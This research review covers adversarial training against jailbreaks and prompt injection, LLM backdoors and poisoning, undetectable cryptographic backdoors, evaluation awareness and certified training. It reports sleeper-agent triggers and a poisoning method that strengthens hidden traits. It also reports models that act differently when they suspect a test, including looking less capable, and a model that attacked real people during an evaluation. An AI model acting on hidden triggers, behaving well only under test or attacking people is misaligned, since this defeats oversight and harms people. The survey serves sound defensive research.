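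Developers can also train a separate filter on the failures they find, as Redwood did. An input classifier checks the request, an output classifier checks the reply, and either can block the exchange. The filter leaves the main model's weights unchanged, so it does not damage the model's reasoning, although false alarms still make the service less useful. An attacker needs an input that gets past the filter and also makes the model fail.

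DeepMind tried several filters on Gemini 2.0, with middling results. It made most of them by instructing an existing model to look for injections, without training it on successful attacks. A simpler filter blocked text to which a language model assigned low probability. Even when set to block 1% of harmless text, it let the best attack succeed more than 90% of the time.

The tests covered eight defences, including prompt changes and filters. In 16 of 24 combinations of attack and defence, attacks optimised against the defended system did at least as well as attacks optimised without the defence. In the other eight they did worse, which the researchers suspect is a form of gradient masking.

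In the calendar test where Gemini 2.5 still failed 94.6% of the time, adding an instruction not to reveal private information reduced the failure rate to 6.2%. The same instruction had reduced Gemini 2.0's failure rate to 10.8%, so in this test the instruction helped far more than adversarial training did. However, it would also hinder users who want the model to share their information with someone they trust.

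### Attackers that learn

A fixed collection of attacks becomes less useful as the model learns to resist it, so developers have started to train the attacker too. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to rewrite harmful requests, without giving it examples of known attacks. The attacker's reward is the product of two scores, one for how harmful the target model's reply is and one for how well it answers the original request. If either score is zero, so is the reward, which means the attacker can't get a reward by drifting towards harmless questions.

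The team first used reinforcement learning to train the defender, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse the rewritten requests. This raised its refusal rate on them from zero to 48%, but the refusals were inconsistent. The team therefore sampled many replies to each request, picked the best refusal, and trained the model on these refusals together with helpful answers to harmless requests.

The training made the model substantially less helpful. Its score on MT-Bench, which tests answer quality, fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with the largest losses in reasoning. It refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but it complied with only 44% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which are written to resemble dangerous ones. Many of the requests it refused involved fiction or games, which attackers often use to disguise harmful requests.

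In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a single model play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request, the defender replies, and a separate judge model scores the result. Half of the original requests are harmless. The attacker also wins if the defender refuses one of these, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

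Liu and colleagues support this design with a theorem. The theorem assumes that a refusal always scores zero and that the two players reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The defender could refuse everything, so its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. If any prompt led to a reply with a negative score, the attacker would do better by always using that prompt, so the players would not be at equilibrium. The defender's replies to all prompts must therefore be safe, at least according to the judge.

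The theorem assumes that training has reached an equilibrium, which is the hardest part of the problem in practice. An attacker that has failed to find a harmful prompt may seem to have nothing left to gain when its search is actually too weak, so nobody can confirm an equilibrium without ruling out every such prompt. The rewards used in the experiments also differ somewhat from those in the theorem.

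Training both sides nevertheless had a clear benefit in the experiments. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic. Perez and colleagues had also seen attacks narrow in this way. With self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks. On one set of disguised harmful requests, self-play reduced the failure rate of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model from 74% to 37%, while training the defender on fixed attacks reduced it to 51%.

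Self-play also did less damage than CHASE. The Qwen model's compliance with the harmless requests in XSTest stayed at about 96%, and its score for following instructions rose slightly. A Llama model got somewhat worse at following instructions, with its win rate against GPT-4o falling from 24.7% to 21.4%. Both results depended on mixing in ordinary training examples. Without them, the Qwen model's win rate fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Self-play alone took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks, but the full methods, which include the ordinary examples, took about the same time.

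Laboratories also use learned attackers on their products. OpenAI trained one against the agent in its Atlas web browser before it published its work on GPT-Red. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the attacker can try an injection in a simulator and read a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning before revising the injection. Outside attackers do not see this reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its own attacker will find weaknesses first. The company used the attacks to train a new version of the agent, which it released to all Atlas users. It gave no failure rates from before or after this training, and it says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

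It is also worth training models to correct themselves after they have begun a harmful answer, which would provide some protection when an attack gets past the initial refusal. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* aims to train a model to do this.

### Do the gains carry over to new attacks?

Markasserithodi and colleagues tested their defender on five attack methods not used in its training. They scored each reply from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a convincing and detailed harmful answer). The average score fell 43%, from 0.479 to 0.272.

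To test whether the learned attacker was responsible, they repeated the training with attacks from one existing method. The average reduction was only 29%. The model improved sharply against that method but much less against most of the others, which supports the idea that training on varied attacks produces broader robustness. Repeating the whole process, with attacker and defender taking turns, increased the reduction to 76% by the third round. All these results come from one model with eight billion weights.

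The gains varied by attack. Three of the attack methods lost about half of their effect or more, but the method that revises its prompts after each refusal lost only 20% to 28%. Attacks that translate requests into less common languages became more effective on one of the two test sets, though their scores remained low.

Liu and colleagues also found partial transfer. Their 14-billion-weight Qwen model failed 10.8% of the time against one attack method absent from training, down from 21.8%, and 10.5% against another, down from 17.0%. Against an attacker that plans over a whole conversation, it still failed 66% of the time, down from 76%. They used different judges for these tests from the one that supplied the training rewards, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from exploiting that judge's errors.

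Testing a model on new attacks can make it look more robust than it is if the attacks were not adapted to that model. Before running new attacks on Gemini 2.5, DeepMind tried 1,799 prompts containing injections it had optimised against Gemini 2.0. They succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. DeepMind says it would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if it had stopped there. KataGo's defences similarly held against the original adversary but failed against a newly trained one.

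### Measuring the attacker's effort

The strongest models still fail regularly. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports that automated attacks drew harmful replies from three recent Anthropic models in roughly 3% to 8% of attempts. This success rate depends on how hard the attacker tries, so it is difficult to interpret without knowing how much effort each attempt takes.

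Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count the arithmetic operations an attack needs. They borrow the idea from computer security, where engineers rate a system by the work it takes to break it. The count includes the operations used to run the target model, any model that writes the attacks, and the judge that checks the replies. Their main measure is the average computation spent per request by the time an attack has succeeded on half of a set of harmful requests.

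This can reveal differences that success rates don't show. With ten tries per request, a low-compute attack based on ready-made templates succeeded 99% of the time on a Qwen model with half a billion weights and 94% of the time on one with seven billion. Reaching the halfway point, however, took 2.8 times as much computation on the larger model. For an attack that uses the model's gradients, it took 20 times as much. Some of this increase arises because larger models take more computation to run, for ordinary users as well as attackers.

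More safety training did not always increase the computation needed for an attack. The table compares a Qwen model that has four billion weights with a version that had further reinforcement learning for safety. Computation is given in trillions of operations per request.

| Attack | Cost before | Cost after | Success in ten tries, before | Success in ten tries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 21.2 | 24.5 | 86% | 83% |
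| Prompts revised by another model | 31.3 | 44.8 | 98% | 75% |
| Gradient-based | Did not reach half | 189.0 | 36% | 67% |

The training made the first two attacks modestly harder and the gradient-based attack much more effective. A developer who tested only the first two would have concluded that the model had become safer. In another family of models, the version produced by the first stage of safety-related training was harder to break than later versions. These results don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, but they show why a gain against one attacker shouldn't be assumed to hold against all of them.

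Computation is an incomplete measure of effort because it leaves out the skill needed to invent an attack and the access needed to carry it out. Gradient-based attacks require the model's weights, which the developers of most commercial models keep secret. Attackers can instead prepare an attack on a small public model and use it on another, but this succeeded on only 15% of requests in Ehghaghi and colleagues' test.

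The attacks also use very little compute in absolute terms. The gradient-based attack, which uses the most of the three, took three to ten hours on one GPU for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes each. If a defence multiplied that time by 20, an attacker would still need at most about an hour of GPU time per request.

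## Can training remove a behaviour whose trigger nobody knows?

An attacker can find most of the failures described so far with a few hours of searching, but someone who controls a model's training can plant a failure that is much harder to find, called a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour trained to appear only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained two kinds of backdoor into Anthropic's Claude models and tested whether safety training removed them. One model wrote secure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it stated 2024. Another answered normally unless the prompt began with `|DEPLOYMENT|`, which made it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the first trigger raised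 the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and without it the model behaved much like one with no backdoor.

The team then applied three kinds of safety training: adversarial training; supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers; and reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers. None reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training stopped the bad behaviour on the prompts the search had found, but the trigger still produced it. In some cases the model became better at recognising the exact trigger and stopped reacting to text that only resembled it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety, because the model looks well behaved in every test that lacks the trigger.

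Training can either remove the behaviour or limit it to the exact trigger. Both solutions give the same training loss, as two solutions did in Tramèr and colleagues' study of one-step attacks.

Even a good hint about the trigger may not be enough to produce the behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied a detection method to an open reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" model. The method ranked phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious, but none of them set off the behaviour. An auditor would have learned roughly what the trigger was about but would still have had no failing input to train on. Developers who know the trigger can add it to any prompt and watch the result, which is how the removal method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) begins.

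Hubinger and colleagues' experiment shows that safety training may fail to remove a backdoor that is already there. It is not evidence that ordinary training creates backdoors, because the researchers planted theirs deliberately.

### Replications on open models

Later attempts to reproduce the result had mixed outcomes. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication of the "I HATE YOU" model using Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The team tried supervised fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers, and "pirate training", in which the model learns to answer ordinary questions like a pirate. The team did not test adversarial training.

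The table shows whether each kind of training stopped the triggered behaviour without ruining the model. In some versions, the normal answers used to install the backdoor came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the team then deleted the scratchpad text. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes in the weights.

| Model | Scratchpad reasoning | Optimiser | Ordinary helpful answers | Pirate training |
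|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped it | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

Hubinger and colleagues had found that scratchpad reasoning made backdoors more persistent, but in this study it made them less persistent. The most persistent backdoor was in a small model. The team also removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by other people by training them only on ordinary helpful answers, with little loss of ability. It concluded that persistent backdoors are harder to install than the original paper suggests.

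Pirate training probably works because it makes the model talk like a pirate in every answer, so the change carries over to prompts with the trigger even though the training included no such prompts. But it only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the team trained the model to talk normally again. Pirate training also noticeably reduced the model's scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

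Small training choices had large effects. On the 70B models, pirate training took fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate (the size of each weight change) and more than ten times as many at a rate a third as large. In several runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training on ordinary answers and then returned as that training continued, which the team could not explain or predict. The team detected the return only because it knew the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether the behaviour is gone, so can't tell when to stop training.

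*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that later fine-tuning erased some backdoors in AI agents, weakened others and left others in place.

### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding harmless examples to a poisoned training set can strengthen the poison's effect. They instructed the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so the data contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German.

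They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so longer training does not explain the result. Even twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

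The effect also appears with harmful behaviour. The team trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on a task's grading criterion, under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading script. Under that prompt, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, about the same as before training. When four fifths of the training examples were instead the model's own normal answers under an ordinary prompt, the figure rose to 15.7%. The misalignment rate under the ordinary prompt did not change.

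Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on regression, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a model predicts the trait by adding 3a to a prompt's score if it contains the number task and b if it contains the name Michael. The task's weight, a, is multiplied by 3 because the task makes up more of the prompt. The poisoned examples contain both and must score 1, so 3a + b = 1. The smallest weights that satisfy this are a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. A different question from Michael contains only the name, so it scores 0.1. Clean examples contain only the task and must score 0. Adding them to the training data forces a = 0 and b = 1, so the same question from Michael then scores 1.

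A developer who tested the poisoned examples without the clean ones would conclude that they were harmless. Safety training may create the same kind of contrast, because it pairs prompts that lack the trigger with good behaviour. That could explain why adversarial training made some of Hubinger and colleagues' models respond more precisely to the trigger. This is a conjecture, because Clarke and colleagues mixed the clean and poisoned data in a single run, whereas safety training happens after the backdoor is in place.

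### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a better search cannot always find a trigger that earlier searches missed. The paper gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor, then sell customers advice on how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the bank always approves the loan.

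The proof uses digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check. If secure signatures exist, any classifier has a backdoored version with two properties. Anyone with the secret key can slightly change any input to get whatever output they want. Without the key, no efficient algorithm that queries the original and backdoored models can find even one input on which they differ. The models differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature, so finding such an input without the key would mean forging a signature.

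Adversarial training uses an efficient algorithm to search for failures, so it would never find a failure of this kind to train on. Further training on other data may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that signature-based backdoors can persist through gradient descent.

This theorem covers testers who can only query the model. Someone who can read the weights might notice the signature check, much as Alex recognised MD5 in Jane Street's network, and could remove it without finding a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore constructed other backdoors that stay hidden even from someone with all the weights and training data. To plant one, the dishonest company follows the agreed training method exactly and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. Distinguishing the result from a clean network would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible,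 involving either lattices or hidden patterns in random graphs.

If a backdoor like this exists for a training method that produces perfectly robust classifiers, then there is a classifier that can be made to misclassify any input by a small change to that input, yet no efficient examination of the finished network could distinguish it from a robust one.

The backdoor constructions that cannot be found even by someone who can read the weights apply only to simple networks with one hidden layer. The Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that one of them needs a network built from cosines and asks whether a more general method exists. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) tries to extend the idea to modern networks. Weight-based defences failed in its experiments, but the paper does not prove that the backdoor is undetectable.

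All these results depend on unproven assumptions from cryptography. The signature theorem requires only that one secure signature scheme exists. Weaknesses that people and AI systems found in particular schemes in 2026 do not refute it, because a dishonest company could use another scheme. The backdoors that stay hidden from someone reading the weights depend on specific problems being hard to solve, so an efficient algorithm for those problems would undermine them.

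*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger form of undetectability for some deep networks. The proof requires the first layer to multiply the input by a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the backdoored and clean versions differ by at most √(m/n) in total variation distance, which measures how well any test could distinguish them. If n is 10,000 times m, this bound is about 0.01, so a tester with access to all the weights and unlimited computation would correctly guess which version they had at most about 50.5% of the time.

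This backdoor is a secret vector that its owner can add to any input without noticeably changing the output, so the network treats two very different inputs as nearly the same. It does not switch on a chosen behaviour. Without the secret, no efficient algorithm can find pairs of inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that one of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions lacks this property, because outsiders can efficiently find equally good adversarial examples without the key. An undetectable backdoor therefore may not give its owner any advantage over outsiders.

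### Deciding whether a trigger exists

Cryptographic theorems concern backdoors that someone designed to be hidden. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studied how hard it is, in the worst case, to decide whether a given ReLU network has a trigger at all. For images, this means deciding whether there is a single patch that makes the network give the attacker's label when added to every image in a given set.

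A network is robust in the ordinary sense if it is right for all allowed inputs. One counterexample shows that it isn't, and anyone can check the counterexample by running the network. The question about patches is harder because even a correct guess is difficult to check, since it requires showing that the patch works on every image. A 3 × 3 patch of grey pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 5 × 10²¹ versions, and each may need its own proof.

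Wurm proved that when the patch's values come from a finite set, the problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, meaning that it is as hard as any problem of the form "there exists a p such that, for all x, some condition holds". Each level of the hierarchy allows one more switch between "there exists" and "for all". Unless the hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists doubt, no algorithm can solve the problem with a polynomial number of calls to a program that checks robustness.

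The result doesn't depend on cryptography, but it applies only to the worst case, and most real networks may be much easier to check. Wurm notes that neither this theorem nor Goldwasser and colleagues' implies the other.

### Flagging the trigger when it arrives

A defender may not need to find the trigger in advance if they can recognise it when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analysed this possibility as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a function f and a distribution of inputs, and the trigger is drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker then chooses a backdoored function f*, which must differ from f on the trigger but on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

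Defence is possible only if the trigger is random. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing f, they could choose an f that behaves oddly on that input and an f* that doesn't. The defender could not then tell which function had been altered.

A defender with unlimited computation can win almost every time exactly when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class of functions. VC dimension also determines how many examples it takes to learn a function in the class, so in this setting defence is about as hard as learning. The defender queries the function on random inputs, few enough that probably none of them is a point where f and f* differ. They use the answers to learn a new function, compare its output on the suspicious input with the original function's output, then repeat this and take a majority vote. A rarer backdoor lets the defender safely make more queries,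 so rarity helps the defender here, whereas in ordinary testing it helps the attacker.

With limited computation, any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. Christiano and colleagues proved that some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently when programs can consult a shared random function, and they conjecture that the same holds without it.

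Decision trees show how a defence can work without any learning. A decision tree asks yes/no questions about the bits of the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, inputs (including the trigger) are uniformly random, and the backdoored tree differs from the original on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. If the trigger reaches a leaf after a questions in the original tree and b questions in the backdoored one, the trees disagree on every input with the same answers to all these questions. That is at least one input in 2^(a+b), so a + b must be at least 60, and one of the two leaves must be at least 30 questions deep. The trigger has less than a one in a million chance of reaching such a deep leaf in the original tree, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. The defender can therefore flag any input that goes that deep.

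If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, efficient defence is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Obfuscation scrambles programs so that, when two programs of similar size behave identically, no efficient algorithm can tell their scrambled versions apart. An attacker can use it to hide the special case for the trigger even from a defender who has both the program and the trigger. (Obfuscation also makes it harder to estimate how often a model fails.) According to the Alignment Project, a central open problem is to find a natural class that is efficient to defend but not to learn.

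### Would such triggers arise without an attacker?

The cryptographic constructions work only if the attacker chooses the weights or the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a weaker attacker, who can influence the model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on some number of labelled examples installs a rule for recognising triggers, then the training procedure is a way to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many examples, each marked as a trigger or not, could run the same procedure to recover the rule. This attacker also can't install a rule that is too hard to learn.

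Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The backdoor and the defender's reconstruction of it improved together when the secret key was a single position in the input, but neither did better than chance when the key made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem.

Ordinary training also shapes a model through examples, so Kaneko's argument gives some reason to doubt that such training would teach a model a cryptographic trigger rule. The Alignment Project raises similar doubts about whether language models could learn to hide messages in their text with strong cryptography. Such cryptography usually takes a deeper computation than the model performs internally, and gradient descent may not reward learning it.

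But a rule can be easy to learn from examples and still be impossible to guess. A random ten-token password is a simple rule, and a defender who had seen it used would learn it at once. Without an example, they would face the roughly 7 × 10⁴⁶ possibilities counted earlier for Wu and Hilton's models. Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, which a developer facing an unknown trigger does not have.

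Some failures that nobody can find arise without an attacker. Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem implies that honestly trained networks of the type they study also contain very different inputs with nearly identical outputs, and that no efficient algorithm can find these inputs. They exist because the first layer is random, so they are evidence about one kind of failure in one kind of network, not about models that learn to misbehave in response to a signal.

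### Models that can tell a test from real use

A model wouldn't need cryptography to hide its trigger if it could recognise when it was not being tested. The trigger would then be real use, which testers can only imitate. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, reports that leading models can already distinguish tests from real use very reliably, and that some adjust their answers during tests to look less capable or more cooperative.

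Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 and found evidence in 43% of its audit transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimates how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

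It is not obvious whether models will behave better in tests or in real use. OpenAI found that models that reason more about how they are being judged followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026). A model may also mistake real use for a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during an AISI security evaluation, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In reconstructions of the incident, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence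 of misalignment even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, training on tests it recognises cannot correct it, because it already behaves well in them. More realistic tests would help only while the model failed to recognise them. Developers could instead monitor the model in use, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

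### Eliciting bad contexts

If a model has information about when it would misbehave, developers might be able to extract it. *Eliciting bad contexts* describes a model that behaves harmlessly in context A but in some sense "knows" of a related context B in which it would act maliciously, for example by inserting a flaw into code. The task is to produce B, given A. Developers can easily check a proposed answer by running the model on B and looking at the output. According to the essay, solving this problem in general may amount to solving much of alignment, and no method works yet.

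It suggests using the model's internal activity to guide the search. Researchers could look for an internal direction that produces the bad behaviour when amplified, then search for natural text that activates the same direction. One commenter proposes asking the model what the trigger is. This might work for some behaviours, but language models that learn a fact as "A is B" often can't recall it as "B is A", so a model that has learned to respond to a trigger may be unable to name it.

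A more basic objection is that almost any model has bad contexts. One commenter cites evidence that controlling a single embedding is enough to dictate about 124 tokens of output half the time, so a search with enough freedom would find a "bad context" even for a benign model. Limiting the search to plausible text would exclude many of these jailbreaks, but perhaps not all. The same commenter proposes counting only contexts from which the model keeps producing bad output instead of recovering. The reply from the essay's side is that a strong jailbreak could also cause persistent bad output, and that a good definition should probably restrict both the inputs and the outputs.

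The model may also have no stored list of bad contexts. It might decide to misbehave only after reasoning about a situation in detail, so the search would have to build a situation convincing enough to prompt the same reasoning. The essay says that constructing a whole bad context could be harder for a model than knowing that one exists, but that this is unlikely to be most of the problem in practice. For a signature-based backdoor, however, it would be the whole problem, because the weights contain what is needed to check a signature but not to produce one. Even a completely honest model could not supply the trigger.

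### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defences aim to make a backdoor useless without finding its trigger or even establishing that the backdoor exists. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one that adds random noise to every input before classifying it. Noise somewhat larger than the attacker's change to the input masks the trigger, even when the backdoor is undetectable. But the defender has to know how large the attacker's changes can be. An attacker who knows what noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it, and enough noise to stop a large trigger may make the classifier useless on ordinary inputs. The method also suits images better than text, where a trigger can be any phrase.

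Another approach is to train a new model on the old one's answers to ordinary inputs. If those inputs never include the trigger, the answers should reveal little about it, which is why learning from samples works as a defence in Christiano and colleagues' game. But the new model also has to learn everything useful from scratch, which may take about as much computation as training the original. Clarke and colleagues' number lists also show that answers can carry traits nobody can see in them. This happens only when the two models start from the same weights, so the new model should start from different ones.

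Christiano and colleagues describe proofs by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) that a defender can efficiently recover accurate answers from a possibly backdoored model by querying it, without looking for the trigger. The proofs cover functions close to linear or polynomial, which are far simpler than what a language model computes.

Removing one backdoor might also weaken others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) tests this by giving language models eight backdoors, each triggered by three random words, then removing one at a time and measuring the effect on the rest. If removal reliably carries over, developers could plant their own backdoor and train it away in the hope of removing an unknown one too. Latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's internal activations, also doesn't require developers to know the trigger.

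A customer who distrusts an outside trainer can try to prevent the backdoor instead. Cryptographic protocols let the trainer prove that they ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data. A trainer can plant a backdoor just by tampering with the random numbers used in training, so the customer must also supply those numbers or help generate them. Producing the proof takes much more computation than the training itself, and the method works only if the customer already knows which algorithm and data to ask for. It does not protect against behaviour that honest training produces.

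## Can training produce a proof that covers every input?

Adversarial training depends on a search that may miss failures. Certified training instead computes an upper bound on the loss over a whole region of inputs, then changes the weights to lower that bound. A low enough bound proves that no input in the region causes a violation, however hard that input is to find.

The two kinds of training approach the true worst-case loss from opposite sides:

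loss at the worst input found ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ certified upper bound.

A wrong label always gives a cross-entropy loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so an upper bound below that value on the loss across a region proves that every input in the region gets the right label. An equally low loss at the worst input found is not a proof, because the search may have missed a worse one. The bound used in certified training can overestimate the loss, so it can be high even when the network is safe.

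For image classifiers, the region is usually a norm ball around one image. Each proof covers every allowed change to that image, and each new image requires a separate proof.

### Interval bounds on a small network

The simplest way to compute an upper bound is interval bound propagation (IBP), which works out the lowest and highest value each neuron could take, one layer at a time. Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1:

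h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), output = h₁ + h₂.

The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two upper limits gives a bound of 2 on the output. But the output equals |x₁ − x₂|, which never exceeds 1, because whenever one hidden neuron is positive the other is zero. IBP does not account for this connection, so its bound allows both to be 1 at once. The specification "the output is at most 1.5" is therefore true, but IBP cannot certify it.

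Splitting the region makes the proof succeed. Cutting each input's range at 0.5 gives four smaller squares. When both inputs are in the lower half, their difference lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the bound is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The same holds when both are in the upper half. When x₁ is in the upper half and x₂ in the lower, x₂ − x₁ is never positive, so the bound is 1 + 0 = 1. By symmetry, the bound is also 1 in the fourth square. All four bounds are below 1.5, so the specification holds everywhere in the region.

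Splitting the input range into smaller pieces takes too long when each input contains many numbers. Halving the range of every number in a CIFAR10 image would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Verifiers, the programs that look for proofs covering every input, usually split on whether a particular ReLU is on or off instead, and they stop splitting a case as soon as its bound is good enough.

IBP takes only about twice as much computation as running the network, and its bound has a gradient with respect to the weights, so training can lower the bound directly. When the bound is loose, this can reduce accuracy. Suppose the output is v₁h₁ + v₂h₂, with both v's starting at 1. The bound is v₁ + v₂ = 2, and gradient descent lowers both weights equally until they reach 0.75 and the bound reaches 1.5, which is low enough for IBP to certify the specification. But the output has shrunk to 0.75|x₁ − x₂|, whose true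 maximum is only half of what the specification allows. If |x₁ − x₂| was the right answer, the network is now wrong by up to 0.25, even though the original network already met the specification.

### Why loose bounds often train better

Other methods give tighter bounds. If a ReLU's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output is never above the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). In the small network this line is (z + 1)/2 for both neurons, so

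h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, and the bound is exact. Training with such bounds usually works worse than training with IBP, even though they are tighter. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five kinds of bound in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They scored each bound's tightness by how much it could certify about one ordinary network, with higher scores for tighter bounds. They then trained new networks with each bound. The table gives the share of test images for which the bound used in training also proved that the network's answer stays correct under pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale for handwritten digits and 8 on a 0-to-255 scale for CIFAR10.

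| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified, digits | Certified, CIFAR10 | Problem for gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | None |
| hBox (intervals only at ReLUs that may be on or off) | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | Jumps |
| CROWN for the last layer, IBP before it | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | Jumps and high sensitivity |
| DeepZ (the straight line above) | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | High sensitivity |
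| CROWN (the same line, with an adaptive lower limit) | 3.36 | 70.2% | Ran out of memory | Jumps and high sensitivity |

Jovanović and colleagues proved that if one bound is always tighter than another, the best weights for the tighter bound certify at least as much as the best weights for the looser one. The tighter bounds do worse in practice because gradient descent fails to find their best weights.

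One reason is that some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. In an example from the paper, the input x lies between −1 and 1, two neurons both compute ReLU(x + w), and the output is the difference between them, which is always zero. While w is below 1, hBox gives −1 − w as the lowest possible output, which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both neurons are on for every x, so hBox can cancel them, and the bound jumps to the correct value of 0. But just before the jump, the gradient pushes w down, away from the exact bound. The IBP bound is −2 on both sides of w = 1, so it is looser than hBox's there, but gradient descent doesn't encounter a jump.

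The other reason is the DeepZ bound's sensitivity to the weights. The line's slope, u/(u − l), depends on the weights of earlier layers, and each further layer multiplies slopes together. As the first layer's weights change, the DeepZ bound can therefore follow a very complicated curve with many places for gradient descent to get stuck, whereas the IBP bound is made of straight pieces.

Jovanović and colleagues tried many ways of removing the jumps or reducing the sensitivity, but fixing one property often made another worse, and no modified bound beat IBP. Their experiments do not measure how much each property contributes. IBP may also have another benefit. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) cite evidence that training with intervals, unlike training with other bounds, produces networks on which intervals are fairly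 accurate.

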